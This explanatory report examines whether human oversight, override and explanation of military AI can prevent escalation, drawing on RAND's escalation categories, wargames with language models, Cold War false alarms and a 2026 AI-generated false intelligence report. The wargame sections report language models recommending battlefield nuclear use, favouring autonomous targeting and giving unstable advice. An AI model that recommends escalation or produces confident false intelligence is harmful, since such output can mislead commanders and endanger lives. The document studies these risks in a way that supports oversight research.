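# Human Oversight, Explanation and Override as Means of Preventing Escalation in Military AI

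## How could human oversight prevent escalation?

Human oversight of military AI means the arrangements that let people check, approve, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, watch for incoming attacks and guide weapons. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nearly everyone wants a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons. The familiar reasons for oversight are moral and legal, since somebody should answer for a decision to kill. A separate argument is that an error in one of these systems could start or widen a war, and a person who steps in might prevent that escalation. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how much time people have and how well they notice mistakes.

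### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force, defines the terms usually used to discuss escalation. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The threshold for escalation can be a border, a type of weapon, or a class of target that both sides have so far spared. Because thresholds are subjective, one side may cross a threshold without knowing it exists.

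Escalation is deliberate when a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy even though this risked pushing neutral states towards Britain.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately without expecting the other to see the act as a serious escalation. When United Nations forces drove into North Korea in late 1950, their leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but it did. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the line that mattered to Beijing was the 38th parallel, far south of the Chinese border at the Yalu River. Historians had long thought that the approach to the Yalu triggered the intervention.

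Accidental escalation comes from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

RAND gives a different remedy for each kind of escalation. A state deters deliberate escalation, reduces inadvertent escalation by making thresholds clear, and limits accidental escalation through training, rules of engagement and firm command. Human oversight of AI mostly helps prevent the inadvertent and accidental kinds. It does little against a leader who wants to escalate, since that leader will approve the AI's recommendations.

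### What people decide in each kind of system

"Military AI" covers software with very little in common, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. When analysing escalation, it helps to separate weapons, decision support, early warning and cyber operations, because people make decisions at a different point in each.

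Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some weapons need that ability only for the last stretch of flight, or when they lose contact with their operators. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based targeting and has flown widely in Ukraine, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). People decide whether to launch such a weapon, where to send it and what kind of object it may strike, but they may have no decisions left to make after launch.

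A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Armed forces and others have had such systems since the 1970s, first as hand-built decision trees and now as models trained on data. Wood and colleagues place them within the "OODA loop", the US officer John Boyd's division of a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the first two stages, the software combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into one picture. In the third, it can generate and rank possible courses of action. The commander still makes the formal decision, but chooses from the software's list using the software's picture of the situation, and the way the software frames the options can sway the choice.

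Early-warning systems look for signs of an attack, such as a missile launch. An officer on duty judges whether a warning is real and whether to pass it up the chain of command. A political leader then decides on a response, and that decision depends heavily on the officer's judgment.

In cyber operations, people choose which network to enter and what damage to allow, but once attacking or defending code is running, it may take many steps without anyone approving each one. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, listed cyberweapons with drones and missiles among the systems that militaries were racing to make more autonomous. An attack on computer networks is also hard to place on any scale of violence. RAND notes that it could count as more intense fighting, a wider war and a more extreme political aim all at once.

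### Loops, overrides and pauses

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops its actions. For escalation, the important difference is what happens when the person does nothing. When an operator is confused or looking elsewhere, the weapon still fires if they are on the loop, but not if they are in it.

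Some American officials have wanted to move from keeping humans in the loop to putting them on the loop. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told the Senate in 2020 that humans should be "on the loop" so that decisions could keep pace with events. By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a person could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, reports both statements and argues that the Pentagon should drop the phrase.

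DiNapoli objects that whether a person is "in the loop" depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the device on, but only on the loop if the process is the control of speed and distance. The same ambiguity arises when a fighter pilot gives a general order to a group of uncrewed aircraft, which then work out how to carry it out. The phrase also sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who presses "approve" without reading is in the loop. This seems right, and it is one reason to be careful with official promises, including those based on the "human judgment" called for in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The labels are still useful if one states which act they refer to. A 2024 White House framework came close to this by barring agencies from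 using AI to take the human out of the loop in actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

A person overrides an AI system by rejecting, changing or cancelling what it recommends or is doing. An override applies to only one output, and the next may arrive a second later. A pause puts the whole system into a safe state until someone with authority restarts it. An explanation describes why the system produced a given output, for example which features of an image led it to label a lorry as a missile launcher. An audit uses trustworthy records to reconstruct afterwards what the system and its operators did. An explanation can help before anyone acts, whereas an audit is useful mainly for establishing what happened, and perhaps for convincing others of it.

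### Four routes from AI to escalation

An AI system, or an analyst relying on it, can lead to escalation by stating something false about the adversary that people then act on. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military began planning action against a Chinese ship during the 2026 war with Iran because of a false AI-assisted report. Such cases fit badly into the standard categories of escalation. The commander deliberately uses force, but RAND points out that escalating on incorrect information resembles an accident. Deterrence is a poor remedy because the side that escalates believes it is responding to something real.

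False reports long predate AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. Readers of such a report lack provenance, the record of the sources and processing steps behind a piece of information.

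A military AI system may have the facts right and still recommend the wrong action. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton expect designers to build systems that maximise the chance of winning, and compare the result to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. A system that scores only the coming battle may likewise rank escalation first, even though a larger war follows if both sides escalate.

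Designers could make the system score options lower if they risk escalation. But they would need to know what would provoke the adversary to escalate, and the Korean War shows how badly a government can misjudge that. Software that learned from American assumptions in 1950 would probably have recommended the advance into North Korea. The ability to override the software would not have protected against this mistake, because the officers reviewing the recommendation held the same assumptions.

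A malfunctioning weapon can do something that nobody ordered. On 6 July 2026, Russia sent a group of AI-guided drones, which their operators could not control, to attack fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One miscalculated its flight path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter (Moffett, 2026, *Faster, not wiser*). Moffett's account does not suggest that the strike widened the war, which was already very violent. The same error near the border of a state not yet at war could carry a far greater risk of escalation.

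Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect such failures because AI models are brittle, meaning that their performance can drop sharply in conditions their training or testing did not cover, even when the change looks trivial to a person. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They also imagine a system guarding a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and either returns fire or recommends doing so. If the system only recommends returning fire, it has made the same mistake, but a person has a chance to reject the recommendation.

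In a **flash war**, the automated systems of two sides react to each other faster than people can follow. Suppose one side's software detects unusual drone movements and starts jamming radio links. The other side's software treats the jamming as preparation for an attack and disperses its missile launchers. The first system detects the launchers moving and recommends striking them, or strikes them. Every component has worked as designed, and any single output might not look absurd.

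The name comes from the "flash crash" on Wall Street on 6 May 2010. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the Dow Jones index fell more than 9 per cent in five minutes and the market lost about a trillion dollars. A large sale of futures contracts set it off, and high-speed trading programs deepened the drop by passing the falling contracts back and forth. Human investors also sold, rather than steadying the market. Exchanges later adopted circuit breakers for individual shares, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy that battlefields have no such device. The reason is as much institutional as technical, since an exchange has authority over all its traders but no one has that authority over both sides in a war. Brown and the other two writers propose a treaty that would make all sides' systems pause when a shared measure of escalation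 rises too fast, but concede that an aggressor might operate just below the trigger.

The flash war argument rests on a loose analogy with share trading, where an order takes microseconds, while ships and troops take hours or days to move. The analogy fits better where military actions are also fast, as in network attacks, jamming and missile defence. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) mocks machine-speed war as something that is always ten years away. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that US forces have struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war with the help of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating. But this was one side moving fast with people approving the strikes, not two machines provoking each other. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) urged the US military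 to evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and to wargame more scenarios. Such work could provide evidence that the flash war argument still mostly lacks.

### Three ways oversight could help

**A person could catch the error before anyone uses force.** This is what most people have in mind when they think of human oversight. It works best for false reports and wrong recommendations, because a person reviews them before anyone acts on them. If a weapon malfunctions, the chance to catch the error may end at launch.

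Human oversight can prevent escalation only if the person has the authority to refuse and enough time to think. They also need some information from outside the system to check its output against. They must then notice the problem and act on it despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alert, despite contrary evidence. Their judgement about escalation must also be better than the machine's when the two differ. If people are more inclined to escalate than the machine, letting them override it makes escalation more likely.

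Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets in a day, 50 of them wrong, and human reviewers catch four in five of the errors. Ten wrong strikes still go ahead. If the reviewers also reject one in twenty of the 950 correct nominations, they block about 48 valid strikes, and their commander will be tempted to tell them to stop interfering. Reducing wrong strikes from 50 to ten is a large improvement if the harm adds up with each strike, but it is less reassuring if hitting a single wrong target, such as an embassy, is enough to draw another country into the conflict.

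A human reviewer might help prevent escalation by slowing the exchange, even without spotting an error. Diplomacy needs time between a model's prediction and a system's action on it, and an article from the United Nations University warns that faster software is shortening that time. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* similarly argues that unintended engagements leave less room to negotiate a way out. Requiring human approval or a pause restores some of the time for diplomacy.

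A human step does not by itself slow anything, though. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes a commander whose system reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several responses. With minutes to answer and no way to check, the commander may take the system's advice. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised a related worry, that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). So the halt has to come before the harmful act, the system has to be safe while stopped, and leaders must be able to use the time gained to learn something or talk to someone.

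Human oversight also depends on whether the state can safely delay its response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that could retaliate after an attack. A government confident in those forces can wait out a doubtful warning, but one that fears losing them in the next ten minutes has a reason to act on it, even if it has a reliable way to pause. If only one side pauses, the other may use the time to regroup or attack.

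**Persuading the adversary.** After an accident or during a crisis, a state may try to convince its rival that an act was unintended or that humans remain in charge. Once a malfunctioning weapon has hit something, this is the only way oversight can still help. It depends on the rival more than the other approaches do, because the rival must receive the message before retaliating and must believe it. In August 1940, Germany would have had about a day to convince Britain that the bombing of London was unintended, and Britain probably would not have listened.

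The state must first find out what happened, which requires records that survived the incident and that nobody could have altered. Its rival will then need a reason to trust those records, since a state that attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. A costly signal can provide that reason, because it is a statement or act that an insincere state would lose too much by making. Useful evidence may also reveal how a weapon works or where it is weak. In a Cold War parallel given by RAND, an American scholar could safely warn that conventional war might make Moscow fear for its nuclear forces, but Soviet leaders could hardly have said so themselves.

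The two messages also undermine each other. The more firmly a government has established that humans control its weapons, the more reason a rival has to assume that any strike was ordered. To claim an accident, the government has to admit that its control failed, and the rival may then wonder which other weapons could fire without orders. Confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps such as hotlines and notifications that reduce misunderstanding between rivals, carry another risk. RAND warns that they can encourage deliberate escalation if the other side takes them as a sign of reluctance to fight.

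## Do people escalate less than AI systems?

Wargame experiments have not shown that people reliably escalate less than AI systems, though arguments for human approval usually assume that they do. In these games, players act for governments in an invented crisis. Most of the AI players have been large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models escalate quickly in some games and very little in others, and the few direct comparisons with people have produced conflicting results.

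### Eight nations run by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and could send messages to the others. A separate model summarized the consequences, and the next day began from that summary. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

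"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at the start, and none brought its scores down significantly by the end. With GPT-3.5, the average nation's daily score rose from about 10 to 26 even in the scenario without an opening conflict. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

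The models differed a great deal, though. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any scenario. In the scenario without an opening conflict, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's were nuclear. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that lacks the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. One of its justifications for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." Because two versions of one model differed so much, it makes little sense to generalise about how "AI" behaves in a crisis.

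The experiment had no human players. Rivera and colleagues write that people tend to be more cautious in similar games, but they base this on other studies. Even in the peaceful scenario, the researchers described some nations as wanting to overturn the existing order, so a person given the same brief might also have started arming.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

A fairer test gives people and models the same problem. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and put them in charge of the American response to a crisis near Taiwan, in which Chinese militia boats surround a US carrier group. In the first move, each team recommends rules for firing and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfires and causes casualties on the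 Chinese boats. In the second move, the team has to respond. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six players in the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets automatically, which could itself cause escalation.

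In the same crisis, whether the models were more or less aggressive than people depended on how the researchers prompted them. The researchers measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions each team took from the number of aggressive ones. When asked for a decision straight away, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. When the models had to write out a discussion among the players first, their aggressiveness rose towards the human level, and GPT-4o exceeded it.

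In one result, expert teams that opened with de-escalatory moves were less likely than the AI models to turn aggressive after the misfire, but an estimated 65 per cent still did. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. With so few teams, the true human figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent, so the advantage over GPT-4 in particular may not be real.

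The experts also argued with each other, which the simulated players rarely did. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the models' discussions. Telling a model that all its players were strict pacifists, or that they were all aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices. A government that consults several simulated advisers may therefore get the same opinion from each of them.

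In another game, the people were clearly more aggressive than the AI. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis that George Mason University staged in December 2023. One team of people and one team simulated by GPT-4 each played senior US officials, while university staff played China against both. The people threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended diplomacy and defensive measures, although late in the game it signalled some willingness to escalate.

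China backed down against the human team but attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced GPT-4, in preparation for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones suggest that the AI team's evident wish to avoid confrontation encouraged the attack. This was a single game, the people playing China were Americans, and they had not been fully separated from the human team's discussions, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would act. The game does show a problem with scoring only one side's moves, as most of these experiments do. That method counts a threat as escalation even if it ends the crisis and treats restraint as safe even if it invites an attack.

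### Telling a model to be careful

If models escalate because of how people set them up, changing the set-up might be enough to prevent it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that any user could make. They used the scenario that starts without a conflict and ran each version ten times.

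They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. They also tried three additions to the prompt, the written instructions and information that the model receives. One summarised research on escalation in about 50 words. The other two were instructions to write private notes before acting, one on balancing the model's objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions and the other on de-escalation.

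| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | not stated | 8% |
| Notes on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

An instruction to think about avoiding escalation reduced it substantially, whereas facts about escalation had little effect. With the de-escalation notes, there were no nuclear actions, compared with roughly six across the ten baseline runs, and violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent. Nations still became more escalatory over the fortnight, but by the last day their scores were about 40 per cent below the baseline.

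Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but the test was unusually easy for instructions of this kind because all eight nations received them at once, whereas a real government can instruct only its own model. The study also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave up everything would have scored very well.

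The choice of model is another difficulty. Elbaum and Panter expected Mistral-7B to be a hard test because it has had little safety training and should escalate more than the models in the original game. If the two sets of scores are comparable, however, it escalated less than GPT-4 and far less than GPT-3.5. Its baseline score was 6.37, while Rivera and colleagues recorded 9.78 for GPT-4 and 20.87 for GPT-3.5 in the same scenario.

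A request for restraint does not always work as intended either. In the carrier game, Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The first two goals may have outweighed the third, as they might for a human officer. Military instructions will usually contain goals that compete in this way.

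### Newer models in nuclear crises

The findings remain complicated with better models. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

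Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. Payne also suspects that the models learned how to escalate during training but not how to give way.

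Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the difference. Still, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only without time pressure could have judged it a restrained adviser.

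The games also included accidents, occasionally replacing a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one that only that player knew was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. In one it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a wider campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited. Deliberate choices had already brought each crisis close to all-out war before the accident started it. A person overseeing an AI system may likewise approve a "limited" step that brings a crisis so close to all-out war that a malfunction could start one.

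The largest of these studies had milder results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave eight models written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers, including those to further scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

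Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference in the model cannot explain its contrasting results. Part of the contrast arises because a game offers many chances to use a weapon, while a question offers only one. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. An independent 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 27 per cent of games, well below GPT-5.2's 64 per cent. The rest of the contrast presumably comes from the setting: an opponent that retaliates, a worsening position and, in many games, a deadline.

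A single answer is also a poor guide to what a model will recommend next time. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the model gave a nuclear answer on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Lowering the temperature would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more restrained. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation and the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 per cent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

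### Machines that decide and people who die

Language models are only one way to hand decisions to machines. The wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* was about a future war in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have autonomous forces. The sides differed in whether people or machines made most of the decisions, and in whether people or machines were in the line of fire. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, has published an account of the moves.

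China relied heavily on AI for its decisions but still had crews aboard many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people and sent more uncrewed craft. On the advice of its AI, China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer. The Americans could not understand what this meant, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down.

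Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, caused casualties and declared victory when the ships withdrew. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was a different game once people had died.

RAND concluded from a wargame that escalation is least likely when people decide and machines are at the front, and most likely when machines decide and people are at the front. The reasoning is sensible, since people have time to reconsider and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) also argues that drones can limit escalation. But each side in RAND's game had one mix of people and machines, and the sides also differed in their aims and weapons, so nobody can tell how much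 the outcome depended on who was deciding.

The sequence of moves does not fit the idea that people are calmer than machines very well either. China's side, which was machine-led, destroyed uncrewed ships and aircraft, and the side where people made more of the decisions was the first to kill anyone. China may have thought it was staying below a threshold because nobody had died, but the other side had a different threshold, so this was inadvertent escalation as defined earlier.

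People may have an advantage in reading an adversary. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that governments send each other, especially signals of de-escalation. Players in its game changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, but an adversary's software might record such a change only as a technical setting. People misread signals too, as the Americans did with the lone destroyer, though in that case a machine had chosen the signal.

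### How far to trust the games

Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, a wargaming specialist at Berkeley, object to drawing lessons about war from games between models. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that a wargame exists to draw out human judgement, so a game without people yields data only about the models. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict what presidents will do. The objection is weaker for oversight, where the question that matters is what a model might recommend to a president.

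They also suggest that the models escalate because of the writing they are trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, resolve and deterrence, with little on how to accept defeat or end a war. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, but they discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the exaggeration but not the doubts. If this explanation is right, the models' aggression comes partly from what people have written, but nobody has tested it directly.

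Wording and scenario details influence the results. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing the country the adviser worked for had a larger effect. Averaged over all eight models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be accurate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But sensitivity to wording is a risk for anyone relying on the advice, because a staff officer's worry will show in the prompt and could change the answer.

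Simulated stakes weaken the human results as much as the models' results. Experts in a wargame do not face the real consequences of a bad choice, so they may be bolder than they would be in office. But they can still take the stakes seriously. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) found that moral judgement emerged among people playing Cold War games at RAND in the 1950s, even though researchers there rarely discussed ethics. Rivera and colleagues cite the same study as finding that heavily computerised games were more likely to end in nuclear use.

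The historical evidence is mixed. Leaders have chosen war many times without using AI, and Rautenbach notes in *Play to Prevent* that human decision-makers' biases tend to favour aggression. But no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while Payne's models used them in most of their games. This is probably the best evidence for human restraint, although the conditions differed. Payne set every game in an acute nuclear crisis, while real leaders have spent most of the decades since 1945 trying to avoid one.

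No large experiment has had experts and current models face the same crisis over many turns against the same opponents. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and the models that Lamparth and colleagues compared with experts are now several generations old.

### Approval rules and cautious instructions

Human approval can reduce escalation even if people are no calmer than machines. Suppose a model would recommend force in 20 crises out of 100 and a commander acting alone would choose it in 40. If force requires both to agree, it happens in at most 20 crises, however aggressive the commander is, and in eight if their judgements are independent. If the decision is the commander's alone, it happens in 40.

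The benefit comes from requiring both the commander and the model to agree, and it shrinks when their decisions are not independent. Automation bias would push the figure back from eight towards 20. The benefit disappears if the commander can order force without the model's agreement, as commanders normally can, because a rule that a person must approve the model's proposals does not limit what that person can order on their own.

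Unstable models also weaken the check because an official who already wants to make a nuclear threat can keep asking until the model recommends one, then present the result as independent support. If a model recommends a threat 20 per cent of the time, staff who ask five times have a 67 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Requiring staff to keep and show every answer would make this tactic harder.

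Models might also help by suggesting options that people have missed. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to explain American policy to the public, none of which the human team had considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these options, and often adopted them, if an assistant had raised them. A model could help in this way even if it were no less prone to escalate than the commander.

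Cautious instructions are easy to add, and the evidence from Mistral-7B is good enough to justify trying them. Before relying on them, a military would need to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use, with deadlines, competing goals and an opponent that has received no such instructions. It would also need to make sure the instructions stay in place during a crisis, when a commander who finds the model's advice too timid can delete them in seconds.

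## When have people stopped a machine's error, and when have they not?

People have stopped several false warnings of nuclear attack, and in 2026 they stopped a military operation that was based on a chatbot's mistake. In other cases, people supervising military systems have shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner, and bombed a school. In most of the successes, somebody looked at evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. In the failures, either there was no such evidence or nobody used it.

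### False alarms of nuclear attack

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Duty officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, whose sensors had detected no launches, and within about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

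On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD had no sign of an attack, and the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. A failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that carried messages out of NORAD had been putting 2s where there should have been zeros. The fault recurred three days later.

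Both faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could bypass them by asking the sensor stations directly. Even so, one false alarm almost reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that no other warning system had detected a launch. Accounts differ on the date, but the hour fits June 1980 better than November 1979.

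The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the sensors were wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false readings. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system because he thought it had entered service too early. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. In Petrov's own accounts, he telephoned them within about five minutes and called the alarm false, though he later put the odds that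 he was right at no better than even.

Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate. He could neither order nor forbid a launch, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation would have required confirmation from other systems. But if he had confirmed the warning, it would have reached leaders who already feared an attack, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

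His reasoning was sound partly because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be true. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that night might be one in 100, and the same alarm would then be right about 91 per cent of the time. An officer who dismisses alarms because an attack seems implausible will therefore usually be right in peacetime, but this reasoning gives the least protection in a crisis.

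### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an error in intelligence analysis nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), following CNN's report of 18 September, describes how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

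The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the format of an official intelligence report and sent it across the military. This second step may have done as much harm as the first. Officers trust that format because they associate it with trained people who have checked their sources, but software can now produce it without any checking. Mixing the sources probably made things worse, since readers who can't tell how much of a conclusion comes from an intercept and how much from a web page may credit all of it to the intercept.

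US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes an extract showing that CNN had four sources for the episode as a whole but fewer for each detail. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air. Officials did not look more closely at the report until then. They learned that the analyst had used AI, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

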